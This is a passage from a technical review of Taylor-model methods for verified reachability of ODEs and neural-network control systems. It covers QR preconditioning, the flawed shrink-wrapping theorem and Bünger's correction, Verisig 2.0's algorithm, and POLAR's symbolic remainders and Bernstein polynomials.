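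Nedialkov and colleagues find that neither blunting nor QR is consistently better. On a five-variable system with distinct negative eigenvalues, blunting propagated the error less well than QR for every multiple they tried. On a three-variable system dominated by a decaying rotation, blunting with small multiples did much better than QR. The multiple of 0.001 that Makino and Berz suggested is not always a good choice, since it can leave the axes almost parallel. Nedialkov and colleagues see no easy way to choose the best multiple, and their theory covers only linear systems with constant coefficients.

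Neher and colleagues tested the main variants on three linear systems with three variables each, starting from a box of half-width 0.001 and integrating to time 100. The middle column of results is for shrink wrapping, which absorbs the remainder into the polynomial. It uses the same matrix as the parallelepiped method, so it has the same weakness. All the bounds are for the first variable.

| System | Basic method | With shrink wrapping | With QR preconditioning |
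|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction only | ±3.7 · 10²² | ±1.5 · 10¹¹¹ | 0.1456 to 0.1473 |
| Rotation only | ±7.9 · 10³⁶ | 1.4922 to 1.4952 | 1.4922 to 1.4952 |
| Contraction and rotation | ±9.2 · 10⁴³ | ±1.6 · 10¹⁰⁷ | 1.3459 to 1.3486 |

Only QR preconditioning succeeded on all three. The basic method failed on pure contraction, and Neher and colleagues could not explain why. They had expected it to succeed, as the corresponding interval method did.

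Makino and Berz also propose a curvilinear variant, which takes its axes from the physics of the problem instead of from the matrix. The first axis points along a reference trajectory. For a body in the solar system, the second points roughly towards the sun and the third is perpendicular to both. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) gives explicit code for all of these variants in verifyode, a solver for the MATLAB toolbox INTLAB.

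### The asteroid computation

The best-known demonstration on a nonlinear problem uses the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11, with three position and three velocity variables. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) reports runs by Ingo Eble with COSY-VI, the solver from Berz's group. The initial positions were uncertain by ±0.5 · 10⁻⁷ and the velocities by ±0.5 · 10⁻⁶. COSY-VI followed the orbit for 23 years without trouble when it used QR preconditioning and blunting, but without preconditioning it completed 2.75 years and not 5.5.

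Bünger takes the results as clear evidence that preconditioning affects long integrations. They are good evidence, but the runs differ in two settings. The run without preconditioning used ordinary shrink wrapping, while the successful run used preconditioning and also blunted the matrices used in shrink wrapping.

Other differences between solvers matter too. Bünger's verifyode, which had no preconditioning at the time, reached about 7.6 years using a new version of shrink wrapping. AWA, Lohner's interval solver, reached 7.4 years. At 5.5 years, verifyode's bound on the first coordinate was slightly narrower than that of the preconditioned COSY-VI (0.00012 against 0.00015). Within COSY-VI, however, preconditioning had already made that bound four times narrower at 2.75 years.

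For one cycle of a two-variable predator–prey model, COSY-VI printed the same bounds with and without preconditioning, although the preconditioned run took 7 seconds instead of 23. Preconditioning seems to improve accuracy only when the error can build up over many steps.

### Verisig 2.0's version, line by line

Ivanov and colleagues apply the QR variant inside the network. They argue that if the set described by the polynomials is slanted, enclosing it in a box makes the term Int(p)·I in Taylor model multiplication too large, so the tool should first rotate the set to line up with the axes. The linear terms are a natural guide for the rotation because they usually contribute most to the excess once every symbol ranges over [−1, 1] and higher powers are at most 1 in magnitude.

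Their Algorithm 1 has eight lines:

1. Take the Taylor models of the network's inputs.
2. Begin a loop over the layers.
3. Multiply by the layer's weights and add the biases, which gives Taylor models of all the pre-activations.
4. Split these into constants c, linear terms M, higher-order terms N and remainders I. Factor M = QR, and write the whole as (Q + c, 0) ∘ (R + QᵀN, QᵀI).
5. Apply the sigmoid or tanh to the left factor, using the Taylor expansion and error bound described in the previous section.
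6. Substitute the right factor into the result, which gives one ordinary Taylor model for each neuron.
7. Go back to line 3 for the next layer.
8. Return the Taylor models of the last layer.

Multiplying out line 4 shows that the composition is correct. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, Q(R + QᵀN + QᵀI) gives M + N plus a remainder that contains I. The left factor is linear and has no remainder, so the only error line 5 creates comes from the expansion.

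Line 6 as printed does not quite match line 4. It puts the constants in the right factor, as Qᵀc, and gives the remainder as I instead of QᵀI. Moving the constants is harmless as long as line 5 expands the activation around the correct midpoint, but changing the remainder can make the error bound invalid. For example, if Q is a rotation by 45 degrees and only the first neuron's pre-activation carries an error, of ±0.01, line 6 gives ±0.0071 for that neuron, which is too narrow, whereas QᵀI gives the correct ±0.01. Line 4 follows from the algebra, so line 6 is probably a misprint.

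The tool must compute a new Q at every layer because each layer has its own weights and each activation bends the set, so the old axes no longer match its shape. Recomposing in line 6 is a separate choice. Ivanov and colleagues note that the tool could instead leave the network's Taylor model as a chain of factors, one per layer, but they expect preconditioning would then help less after the first layer, since the innermost factor would hold most of the variation. A later Q would be based on the outer factor alone and would miss much of the set's shape.

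Solvers for differential equations have that drawback, but they never have to convert the error back to the original axes to continue. Verisig 2.0 has better information for choosing Q at each layer, but has the disadvantage of applying Qᵀ and then Q every time.

### A slanted set with two neurons

A layer with two neurons and two starting symbols shows both the attraction of the method and its limits. Let the constants, higher-order terms and remainders be zero, and let

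M = [[0.3, 0.1], [0.4, 0.2]]

The pre-activations are z₁ = 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. They fill a thin, slanted parallelogram with an area of 4 · |0.3 · 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.4| = 0.08. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-widths 0.4 and 0.6, so its area is 0.8 · 1.2 = 0.96.

The first column of M has length 0.5, which gives

Q = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], R = [[0.5, 0.22], [0, 0.04]]

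In the new coordinates, the set lies within ±0.72 along the first axis and ±0.04 along the second. This aligned box has an area of 1.44 · 0.08 ≈ 0.115, which is less than 1.5 times the area of the true set. The ordinary box has twelve times the area of the true set.

These numbers also show why the left factor needs scaling. Line 5 applies the activation to Q. If the tool let the coordinates of Q range over all of [−1, 1], it would bound both pre-activations by ±(0.6 + 0.8) = ±1.4. The cubic error bound for a second-order tanh expansion would then be 0.91, which makes the result useless for a function that never exceeds 1. If all the weights were three times as large, the bound of ±1.4 would be false, because z₂ would range over ±1.8. The tool has to restrict the coordinates to ±0.72 and ±0.04, or scale Q by those numbers.

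Ivanov and colleagues normalize the starting symbols but do not describe any such scaling of the left factor. A sound implementation must do something equivalent, and one would have to read Verisig 2.0's source code to find out how it does this.

### Layers wider than the state

The example has as many neurons as starting symbols, which rarely happens in practice. The benchmark networks have between 16 and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and the plants have at most six state variables. For 20 neurons and two state variables, M is a 20 × 2 matrix, which can be factored in two standard ways.

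The full factorization makes Q a 20 × 20 matrix. The formula in line 4 stays correct, but the left factor now has 20 variables instead of two. A general second-order polynomial has 231 coefficients in 20 variables, compared with six in two variables. With 200 neurons, each neuron's polynomial would have 20,301. Eighteen of the 20 axes are also arbitrary, because the two columns of M determine only the first two.

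The reduced factorization makes Q a 20 × 2 matrix and keeps the left factor small. M = QR still holds, but QQᵀ is no longer the identity, so multiplying N and I by Qᵀ and then by Q discards any part of them outside the plane spanned by the columns of M. In general, some of the curvature and most of the remainder lie outside that plane, and the tool would have to carry those parts separately to keep the enclosure valid.

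The description of Algorithm 1 does not mention either version, so this question too cannot be answered without the source code. When the output layer has a single neuron, M is a single row and Q is 1 or −1, so preconditioning changes nothing.

### What an activation function sees

Each neuron applies tanh or the sigmoid to its own pre-activation, and only the range of that one number determines the expansion error. The case for preconditioning in the network rests instead on the difference between areas of 0.96 and 0.115, although no activation function receives the two-dimensional set.

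For the first neuron, this number is 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂. Each symbol occurs once, so interval arithmetic returns the exact range, ±0.4, however slanted the set is. Using the aligned box widens the bound to ±(0.6 · 0.72 + 0.8 · 0.04) = ±0.464, because the box's corners extend beyond the parallelogram. This raises the tanh expansion error by 56 percent, from 0.021 to 0.033. For the second neuron, both methods give ±0.6.

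The bound from the aligned box can equal the direct bound but cannot be tighter, because each coefficient in a row of M is a sum of products of entries of Q and R, and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. The same holds for the higher-order terms if the tool bounds them term by term. A tool could avoid this loss by using the direct bound to choose the expansion interval and keeping Q for the rest of the calculation.

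Preconditioning also widens the remainder that arrives from earlier layers. Suppose both pre-activations carry an error of ±0.01. Multiplying by Qᵀ turns this into ±0.014 along each new axis, and the substitution in line 6 turns it into ±0.0196 for each neuron, before accounting for the slope of the activation. For the first neuron, with tanh, the outgoing remainder is about ±0.033 without preconditioning and ±0.057 with it. If all neurons have equal errors, these two steps can widen the remainder by up to a factor of n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer.

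The product Int(p)·I disappears from line 5, as Ivanov and colleagues intend, because the left factor has no remainder to multiply. It reappears in line 6, when the tool substitutes a right factor with a remainder into the quadratic terms of the expansion.

An ordinary box around a slanted set does cause overestimation when a computation combines several coordinates. For example, the weighted sum −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ has a true range of ±0.04. The aligned box gives exactly that range, while the ordinary box gives ±0.68. Preconditioning helps a differential equation solver in this situation. In a network, the sums occur in line 3, where the next layer's weights combine the outputs of the layer before it. But the polynomial parts of Taylor models already handle such sums without any box, and here the terms in x₁ cancel to leave 0.04x₂.

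Only the remainders enter those sums as a box, and line 3 multiplies them by the weights before line 4 computes the new axes. In the previous section's example, 20 inputs with weights of ±0.2 make the remainder four times as wide, and this widening happens before preconditioning starts. To prevent it, the tool would have to keep the errors in a separate factor across several layers or control steps, so that it could multiply the matrices together first. It can't do this within the network because it recomposes after every layer.

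So in the algorithm as printed, preconditioning has no clear way to tighten the result of a single layer and several ways to loosen it. Implementation details might still make it help in practice, for instance if substituting a simpler left factor leads to smaller truncation errors. Only an experiment could show that, and Ivanov and colleagues report no test of preconditioning alone. Their baseline is the earlier Verisig, which lacks both preconditioning and shrink wrapping and also uses older code. They describe preconditioning as particularly useful for the adaptive cruise control benchmark because of its larger input space, but they compare the two complete tools there as well. The improvement over the earlier tool is real but could be due mostly to shrink wrapping.

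## What does shrink wrapping do, and when is it sound?

Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model with one that describes a slightly larger set but has no remainder, or only a tiny one for rounding errors. Makino and Berz invented both shrink wrapping and preconditioning for long integrations of differential equations. Their theorem about how much larger the new set must be was false, and other researchers have since corrected it. Verisig 2.0 uses a cruder rule that does not depend on the theorem.

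### Why a larger set can give tighter results

Bünger illustrates the benefit by squaring the Taylor model x + [−δ, δ], with x in [−1, 1]. Let δ = 0.1.

- Without shrink wrapping, the square is x² with a remainder of ±(2 · 0.1 + 0.1²) = ±0.21, so its range is [−0.21, 1.21].
- Shrink wrapping first turns the model into 1.1x. The square is then 1.21x², and its range is [0, 1.21].

Both models describe the same interval, [−1.1, 1.1], so shrink wrapping does not enlarge the set here. Taylor model arithmetic treats the errors in the two factors as independent, so one factor can be slightly negative while the other is slightly positive. Once the error is part of the coefficient, both factors always have the same sign.

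Shrink wrapping also weakens the wrapping effect. If the square (z₁, z₂) has a remainder of ±0.01 in each coordinate and is rotated eight times by 45 degrees, the remainder grows by a factor of 16, so the final bounds are ±1.16. If the tool first replaces the model with (1.01z₁, 1.01z₂), the rotations change only the coefficients, and the final bounds are ±1.01.

The new model contains every value that the old one contained, but not necessarily at the same x. For example, the old model x + [−0.1, 0.1] allows the true value at x = 0 to be 0.1, but the new model 1.1x gives 0 there and reaches 0.1 only at x = 1/11. As with preconditioning, this is harmless because the rest of the computation depends only on the present state. However, the symbols no longer represent the original starting states.

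The state variables share their symbols, so a tool has to wrap all of them together. For example, a quarter turn of the oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ takes (0.5z₁, 0.5z₂) to (0.5z₂, −0.5z₁). A tool that rewrote only the first variable, as 0.5z₁, would get (0.5z₁, −0.5z₁). The two variables would then always add up to zero, so the computed set would be a line segment instead of a square.

Bünger notes that no complete error analysis explains why shrink wrapping works so well, and that the evidence for it is numerical. Makino and Berz tested it on a two-variable map that stretches each point away from the origin and then exactly undoes the stretch, so any lasting growth comes from the method. They plot the error over 2,500 steps without shrink wrapping and over 100,000 steps with it.

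### Makino and Berz's factor

The original method starts by normalizing the Taylor model. The solver subtracts the constant terms and multiplies the rest by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. This gives x + S(x) plus a remainder, where x is the vector of symbols, each in [−1, 1], and S contains the other terms of the polynomial. The shrink wrap factor is

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s))

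where

- v is the number of variables,
- d is a number such that the normalized remainder lies within ±d in every coordinate,
- s is an upper bound on the absolute value of every component of S,
- t is an upper bound on the absolute value of every partial derivative of every component of S.

The theorem shows that if s < 1 and vt < 1, multiplying the polynomial by q produces a set containing the old polynomial's set together with its remainder. The solver can then set the remainder to zero and put the constants and the linear matrix back.

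Neher and colleagues work through the pair 2 + 4a + ½a² ± 0.2 and 1 + 3b + ab ± 0.1, with a and b in [−1, 1]. Removing the constants and dividing by 4 and 3 gives a + a²/8 ± 0.05 and b + ab/3 ± 0.034. The bounds s = t = 1/3 and d = 0.05 are valid, so q = 1 + 0.05/(2/3 · 2/3) = 1.1125. The wrapped pair is 2 + 4.45a + 0.556a² and 1 + 3.3375b + 1.1125ab. (The paper prints the coefficient of b as 287/80, but 3 · 1.1125 is 267/80.)

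The factor is usually much closer to 1. For the asteroid 1997 XF11, Makino and Berz give typical values of d = 10⁻⁷ and s = t = 10⁻⁴, so each wrapping enlarges the set by about one part in ten million. They also note that the nonlinear terms must stay small and that the inverse of the linear matrix must not enlarge the remainder much. The parallelepiped method shares the second limitation.

### The counterexample

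Bünger's first counterexample has two variables and the polynomial map

M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99)

with d = 0.0052. The bounds s = 0.99 and t = 0.48 meet the theorem's conditions, so q = 1 + 0.0052/(0.52 · 0.01) = 2.

The corner x = (1, 1) maps to the point (1, 0.25). According to the theorem, the doubled set should contain this point. A point lies in the doubled set exactly when half of it lies in the original set, so the original set would have to contain (0.5, 0.125). But when the first coordinate is 0.5, the second coordinate in the original set is at most 1 + 0.06 − 0.99 = 0.07. The doubled set therefore misses (1, 0.25), although this point was in the old set even without its remainder.

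The error is in the last step of the proof. Makino and Berz observe that a box of half-width 1 − s, centred at the origin, fits inside the set, and that multiplying by q moves the sides of this box outward by (1 − s)(q − 1). They conclude that the border of the whole set moves outward by at least as much in every coordinate direction. This does not follow, because multiplication moves each point along a line from the origin, so a curved border can end up lower than before at a given position. In the counterexample, the inner box has a half-width of only 0.01, and the upper border of the set at first coordinate 1 drops from 0.25 to 0.14.

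The theorem can fail even without a constant term like −0.99, which normalization removes. Bünger's second example, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = α(x₁² − x₂²), has no constant or linear terms, yet the theorem fails for every α between 0 and 1/4 and every d up to 1/20. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, q is about 1.007, and the point (0.995, 1.005) belongs to the old set with its remainder but lies about 0.0004 above the border of the new one. Since s, t and d can be arbitrarily small in this example, requiring them to be small does not make the theorem true.

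The omission shrinks with the nonlinear terms. If α = 0.00005 and d = 10⁻⁷, close to the typical values for the asteroid, the same construction leaves out its point by only about 5 · 10⁻¹². The published orbits are therefore probably close to correct, but the method does not prove anything about them because it can leave out true states, even if only by a small amount.

Two solvers, COSY-VI and RIOT, relied on the flawed theorem. COSY-VI had shrink wrapping switched on in all the asteroid runs described earlier. RIOT, which Ingo Eble wrote for his dissertation, always uses shrink wrapping, and Bünger warns that it may therefore not produce correct, verified results.

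### Stretching the domain instead

Bünger's correction multiplies the symbols by q before applying the polynomial, so p(x) becomes p(qx). Linear terms grow by a factor of q as before, quadratic terms by q², and so on. The enlarged domain contains the old one, so the new set contains every point of the old polynomial's set, including points such as (1, 0.25). One must still prove that the new set also contains the remainder.

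The simplest version of his lemma concerns a map f(x) = x + g(x) in n variables, with a remainder of ±r in each coordinate. Write B for the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. If every partial derivative of g is at most t in absolute value on the enlarged box qB, where nt < 1 and

q = 1 + r/(1 − nt)

then f(qB) contains f(B) together with the remainder.

To prove this, take any point x̂ in B and any error e within ±r. We need a point x in qB with f(x) = f(x̂) + e. Since f(x) = x + g(x), this is the same as

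x = f(x̂) + e − g(x)

If h(x) is the right-hand side, a solution is a fixed point of h, meaning a point that h maps to itself. The small box around x̂ with half-width q − 1 lies inside qB. For any x in this box, h(x) − x̂ = g(x̂) − g(x) + e. In each coordinate, g(x̂) − g(x) is at most nt(q − 1) in size, because of the bound on the derivatives, and e is at most r. These bounds add up to q − 1 by the choice of q, so h maps the small box into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a box into itself has a fixed point, so there is a solution in qB.

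In practice Bünger uses a refined version that stretches each variable by its own factor, which he reports gives much better results. The simple lemma does not apply to his first counterexample, because the lemma's condition on the derivatives leaves too little room for the remainder. The refined version needs to stretch the two variables by factors of only about 1.005 and 1.008.

The derivative bounds must hold on the stretched box, but the size of that box depends on the derivative bounds. Bünger's algorithm estimates the stretch in up to three passes, enlarges the estimate slightly, and checks that it satisfies the condition. If any stretch factor exceeds 1.01, the algorithm abandons shrink wrapping and tries a simpler method, such as enclosing the set in a parallelotope (a slanted box, the higher-dimensional form of a parallelogram). It also abandons shrink wrapping if the linear matrix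 is too close to singular.

Bünger's verifyode and JuliaIntervals' *TaylorModels.jl*, a Julia package, both use the correction. But a sound version of shrink wrapping is not necessarily the best choice for a differential equation. INTLAB's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox* compares shrink wrapping with QR preconditioning in verifyode on two standard systems, the Lorenz system (a chaotic model with three variables) and the van der Pol system (an oscillator with two).

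| System | Method | Final width of first variable | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Shrink wrapping | 0.0471 | 152 s |
| Lorenz | QR preconditioning | 0.0348 | 40 s |
| Van der Pol | Shrink wrapping | 0.0373 | 20 s |
| Van der Pol | Shrink wrapping with blunting | 0.0205 | 34 s |
| Van der Pol | QR preconditioning | 0.0185 | 9 s |

QR preconditioning was faster than shrink wrapping and gave tighter enclosures on each system. Blunting, which pulls nearly parallel axes apart, removed most of the difference in width for van der Pol but took the most time.

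### Verisig 2.0's box rule

Verisig 2.0 does not compute a shrink wrap factor. It bounds every state variable by an interval and starts again from the resulting box. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, write the rule out in full. If a state variable lies in [a, b], its new Taylor model is

(a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2) · w

with no remainder, where w is a symbol in [−1, 1] that belongs to this variable alone. This is the same formula that turns the initial box into a Taylor model at the start of the analysis.

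The rule is sound whether or not Makino and Berz's theorem holds, because it uses no computed factor and no claim about how a curved border moves. The interval bounds contain every possible value of each variable, so the box contains every possible combination of values, and the formula describes exactly that box. The tool only has to round outward and replace all the state variables at the same time.

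Ivanov and colleagues considered the more elaborate approach and report that the simpler rule caused no loss of precision in initial experiments, but they do not give the results. They also describe the elaborate approach slightly wrongly, as multiplying only the higher-order terms by q. A linear Taylor model has no such terms, so no value of q could absorb its remainder.

The box rule discards the correlation between state variables. Suppose two cars have the positions 10 + 0.5z and 4 + 0.5z, each with a remainder of ±0.01. Both positions depend on the same z, so the z terms cancel and the distance between the cars is 6 ± 0.02. After wrapping, the positions are 10 + 0.51w₁ and 4 + 0.51w₂, and the distance is 6 ± 1.02. The property that the cars stay at least 5.5 apart was provable before wrapping, but the result is now Unknown.

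Bünger's methods keep much more of this information. The slanted set from the previous section has a box with twelve times its area. If both variables have a remainder of ±0.01, a parallelotope along the set's axes can absorb it with only 55 percent more area than the set. The gap widens quickly with the number of variables. For a six-variable state made of three such pairs, the box would have over 1,700 times the volume of the set, and the parallelotope less than four times.

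The box rule also cuts the link to the initial state. The final Taylor model is a polynomial in the symbols from the last wrapping, so the user cannot tell from it which part of the starting box leads to a violation or should be divided more finely. This does not affect the verdict. Correlations that arise after the wrapping are kept, because the network's output at the next control step is a polynomial in the new symbols. Feedback can therefore still cancel terms, as it did for the controller that outputs −x.

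### When to wrap

Verisig 2.0 applies shrink wrapping when the remainder is larger than both 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent of the Taylor model's total range. The 10⁻⁶ limit matters when the controller has driven all trajectories close together. If the total range is only 10⁻⁵ wide, a harmless remainder of 10⁻⁷ would already be 1 percent of it.

Waiting too long to shrink wrap lets the remainder grow as it would in interval arithmetic. But Ivanov and colleagues warn that wrapping too often adds error by repeatedly discarding useful information. This error can be much larger than the 1 percent remainder. Absorbing a remainder of that size hardly enlarges a set that is already close to a box, but if the set has rotated since the last wrapping, the new box brings back the wrapping effect, although less often.

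A better trigger might therefore compare the remainder with the volume that a new box would add. Ivanov and colleagues do not test other thresholds or explain how they chose these. They credit shrink wrapping with keeping the reachable sets small on the two-variable benchmark, where the sets computed by ReachNN*, a later version of ReachNN, eventually grow fast. However, the two tools differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of shrink wrapping.

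### Controllers that run gradient descent

More direct evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who extended Verisig in 2026 to a controller that plans a short sequence of future control inputs at every control step instead of evaluating a trained network. The controller starts with all the planned inputs at zero, improves them with a fixed number of gradient descent steps on a cost function, and applies only the first input to the plant.

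Le and colleagues treat gradient descent as a second dynamical system inside the physical one. The physical state contains positions, angles and speeds, and the digital state contains the planned inputs. Their planar quadcopter, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, has six physical variables and eight digital ones, because it plans two inputs over four steps. Their cartpole, a cart that must balance a pole, has four physical and six digital variables. The formulas are also far more complicated than those for a layer of tanh neurons. For the cartpole, the derivative of the cost with respect to one planned input is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

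Wrapping all of these variables in one box would lose too much, so the tool wraps the physical and digital states separately. The physical state gets the ordinary box rule. In the digital state, each variable keeps its polynomial in the physical symbols, and only its remainder becomes a new symbol. A remainder [a, b] turns into

(a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2) · z

with z in [−1, 1]. This step does not enlarge the set at all. It also preserves the dependence of the planned inputs on the physical state, which a box would destroy.

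Representing the remainder as a symbol keeps the error smaller. Suppose a single planned input has the Taylor model 0.5x ± 0.02, where x is a physical symbol, and each gradient step subtracts 0.4 times the current value. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic gives 0.3x ± 0.028 after one step, because it adds the remainders 0.02 and 0.008. If the remainder is a symbol z, the model starts as 0.5x + 0.02z and becomes 0.3x + 0.012z. After five steps, the error is about ±0.108 with ordinary arithmetic and ±0.0016 with the symbol. The dependency problem is severe in gradient descent because each step subtracts from the plan something that depends on the plan.

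Every digital wrapping adds symbols, so the tool must also remove them, which Le and colleagues call shrink unwrapping. The tool bounds all terms that contain a digital symbol by an interval and moves them into the remainder. In the example, 0.3x + 0.012z becomes 0.3x ± 0.012. The tool does this before each new digital wrapping and again before it passes the control input to the plant. Because the next control step starts from a plan of zeros, no old digital symbols remain when the tool wraps the physical state.

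The paper's formal definition of shrink wrapping is too weak, because it requires only that each variable's new range contain its old one. It would therefore allow the square (z₁, z₂) to be replaced with the diagonal line (z₁, z₁), which has the same range in each coordinate but omits almost all of the square. The rules the tool applies avoid this problem because they give each variable its own new symbol.

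Le and colleagues test the method on a quadcopter and a cartpole, whose controllers act ten times per second. The aim is to show that each system reaches a small box around the origin within five seconds. They compare the full method with a version without shrink wrapping and a version without symbolic remainders, which here carry the errors of the predicted states as temporary symbols. Without shrink wrapping, the bounds were too loose to verify either system. Without symbolic remainders, the quadcopter's bounds stayed fairly tight, but the cartpole's diverged after the cart reversed direction.

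Unlike the Verisig 2.0 experiments, this comparison isolates the effect of shrink wrapping, and it shows that some form of it was necessary here. Le and colleagues did not test wrapping everything in one box, so the comparison does not show whether separate wrapping is better. Their result also may not carry over to neural networks, which do not repeatedly update their own output.

The verified starting sets are very small. The quadcopter's two position coordinates vary by ±1e−5 around −1, and its rotation and speeds start at exactly zero. The cartpole starts at a position between −0.0101 and −0.01, with a single angle and no motion. Even so, the analysis took 4,237 seconds for the quadcopter and 19,570 seconds for the cartpole on one processor core. Covering one square centimetre of starting positions for the quadcopter would take 250,000 boxes of the size tested, or about 34 years on one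 core at the same speed.

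## What other ways are there to keep the error small?

Verisig 2.0 evaluates the remainder as an interval at every layer, so errors that could have cancelled in a later layer don't. A tool can avoid much of this loss by multiplying the layers' matrices together first and applying the product to the interval once. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) call this a symbolic remainder in *POLAR*. Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan proposed the idea in 2016 for differential equations, and POLAR adapts it to networks. POLAR also adds a second kind of polynomial for the activation functions, which lets it handle ReLU. Its successor, POLAR-Express (Wang and colleagues), keeps both ideas and can run the network computation on several processor threads.

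### A remainder as a matrix times an interval

Suppose the Taylor model entering the network has polynomials p and remainders I. Layer 1 has the weights W₁ and biases B₁. Split each neuron's activation polynomial into its linear term and everything else. The slopes of the linear terms form a diagonal matrix Q₁, h₁ stands for the constants and higher powers, and R₁ is the expansion error. The output of the layer is then

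Q₁W₁p + Q₁B₁ + h₁(W₁(p + I) + B₁) + R₁ + Q₁W₁I

Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic turns everything except the last term into a polynomial q₁ with a remainder J₁. The tool does not evaluate the last term. It stores the matrix Q₁W₁ and the interval I side by side:

Layer 1: q₁ + J₁ + (Q₁W₁)·I

Layer 2 multiplies both errors by Q₂W₂ and adds a new one:

Layer 2: q₂ + J₂ + (Q₂W₂)·J₁ + (Q₂W₂Q₁W₁)·I

Each further layer multiplies every stored matrix by that layer's QW and adds one more remainder to the list. After the last layer, the tool evaluates each product as an interval and sums the results.

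Take two layers with two neurons each, slopes of 1, and the weights

W₁ = [[0.7, 0.7], [−0.7, 0.7]], W₂ = [[0.7, −0.7], [0.7, 0.7]]

The second layer undoes the first layer's rotation of the set. If each input has an error of ±0.01, interval arithmetic gives ±0.014 after the first layer and ±0.0196 after the second. The product W₂W₁ is 0.98 times the identity matrix, so the symbolic remainder gives ±0.0098 after both layers.

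The saving grows with the width of the layers. In the earlier example, three layers with 20 inputs per neuron and weights of ±0.2 widened a remainder by a factor of 64. If the signs of the weights are random, the product of the three matrices widens it by a factor of only about 2.5 on average.

Only the linear part of the error benefits. To bound h₂, the tool must evaluate the stored errors as intervals, and it puts the result into J₂. The part from h₂ is usually smaller. For the tanh neuron from the earlier example, an incoming error of ±0.01 grew to ±0.0115, of which ±0.0096 came from the linear term. But each layer's new expansion error is as large as before and still depends on the width of the pre-activation.

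The extra work is modest for typical controllers. Layer i updates i − 1 stored matrices, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers, rather than linearly as in ordinary propagation. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer needs only six updates.

### A test of symbolic remainders alone

Huang and colleagues switched their two techniques on and off separately in tests on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose controller had three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table gives the width, in thousandths, of the altitude's remainder after 50 control steps. The starting set's radius is the half-width of its uncertain coordinates, and "Unknown" means the tool could not complete all 50 steps.

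| Starting radius | Order | Plain Taylor models | Bernstein only | Symbolic remainders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 2 | Unknown | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 37 |

Symbolic remainders made the final remainder roughly five to eight times narrower in every case where the version without them finished. They also saved time when the starting set was large. At radius 0.2 and order 3, the run took 412 seconds instead of 721, presumably because tighter sets are easier to propagate through the plant.

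The altitude had to reach a window 0.12 wide, and at the smallest radius the remainder is negligible next to that width even in the plain version. The benefit matters at larger radii, where the plain version starts to fail.

This is good evidence that symbolic remainders work, although it comes from a single plant. It does not show that they work better than Verisig 2.0's techniques, because the plain version uses neither preconditioning nor shrink wrapping in the network. Huang and colleagues state that composing Taylor models overestimates even with both techniques, but this experiment does not test that claim.

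### Bernstein polynomials for activation functions

POLAR's other addition replaces some of the Taylor expansions. The Bernstein polynomial of order k for a function f on [a, b] is

p(x) = Σ f(a + (i/k)(b − a)) · C(k, i) · sⁱ(1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with s = (x − a)/(b − a)

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. It is a weighted average of k + 1 values of f, with weights that shift from the left end to the right as x does. It uses no derivatives, so f only has to be continuous.

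To bound the error, the tool divides [a, b] into m equal cells and compares the two functions at the midpoint c of each cell:

ε = (largest |p(c) − f(c)|) + L(b − a)/m

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the activation function. Between a midpoint and the edge of its cell, f can change by at most L(b − a)/(2m). The same limit holds for p, because a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the steepest part of the function it approximates. The last term is the sum of these two bounds.

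An activation function has only one input, so this avoids the huge grids of *ReachNN*. For tanh, where L = 1, a thousand samples on an interval of width 1 reduce the last term to 0.001, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

For the tanh neuron with pre-activation in [−0.3, 0.7], the second-order Taylor expansion had an error bound of 0.042. The Bernstein polynomial of order 2 stays within about 0.027 of tanh, and its error bound computed with 100 samples is about 0.037, slightly lower than the Taylor bound. Halving the interval around the same midpoint reduces the Taylor bound to 0.005 but the Bernstein bound only to 0.011. This fits what Huang and colleagues observed on the quadrotor, where the tool used a Bernstein polynomial for less than 10 percent of the neurons, and more often when the remainders were large.

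One might expect the tool to choose whichever polynomial has the smaller error. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid:

- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−0.000079, 0.000192]
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder ±0.000242

The first polynomial has the narrower remainder. They then substitute the Taylor model 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1 for x, with y in [−1, 1], and report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the first polynomial and [−0.0253, 0.0253] for the second, so the less accurate approximation has the narrower remainder after substitution.

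The printed remainders are in the right order, but the gap between them is too large. Third-order Taylor model arithmetic gives a remainder of about [−0.0255, 0.0257] for the first polynomial, only about 2 percent wider than for the second. Most of each remainder is the incoming error of ±0.1 multiplied by the linear coefficient, which is 0.25 for the first polynomial and 0.24855 for the second. POLAR therefore substitutes into both polynomials and keeps the result with the smaller remainder.

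### Why this admits ReLU

The general sampled bound already covers ReLU, since ReLU is continuous and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A tighter bound needs no samples. ReLU is convex, and the Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below it. If the interval contains zero, the gap between polynomial and ReLU widens up to x = 0 and then narrows, so the largest gap is p(0). Lowering the polynomial by half of that gap centres the error, which gives the Taylor model

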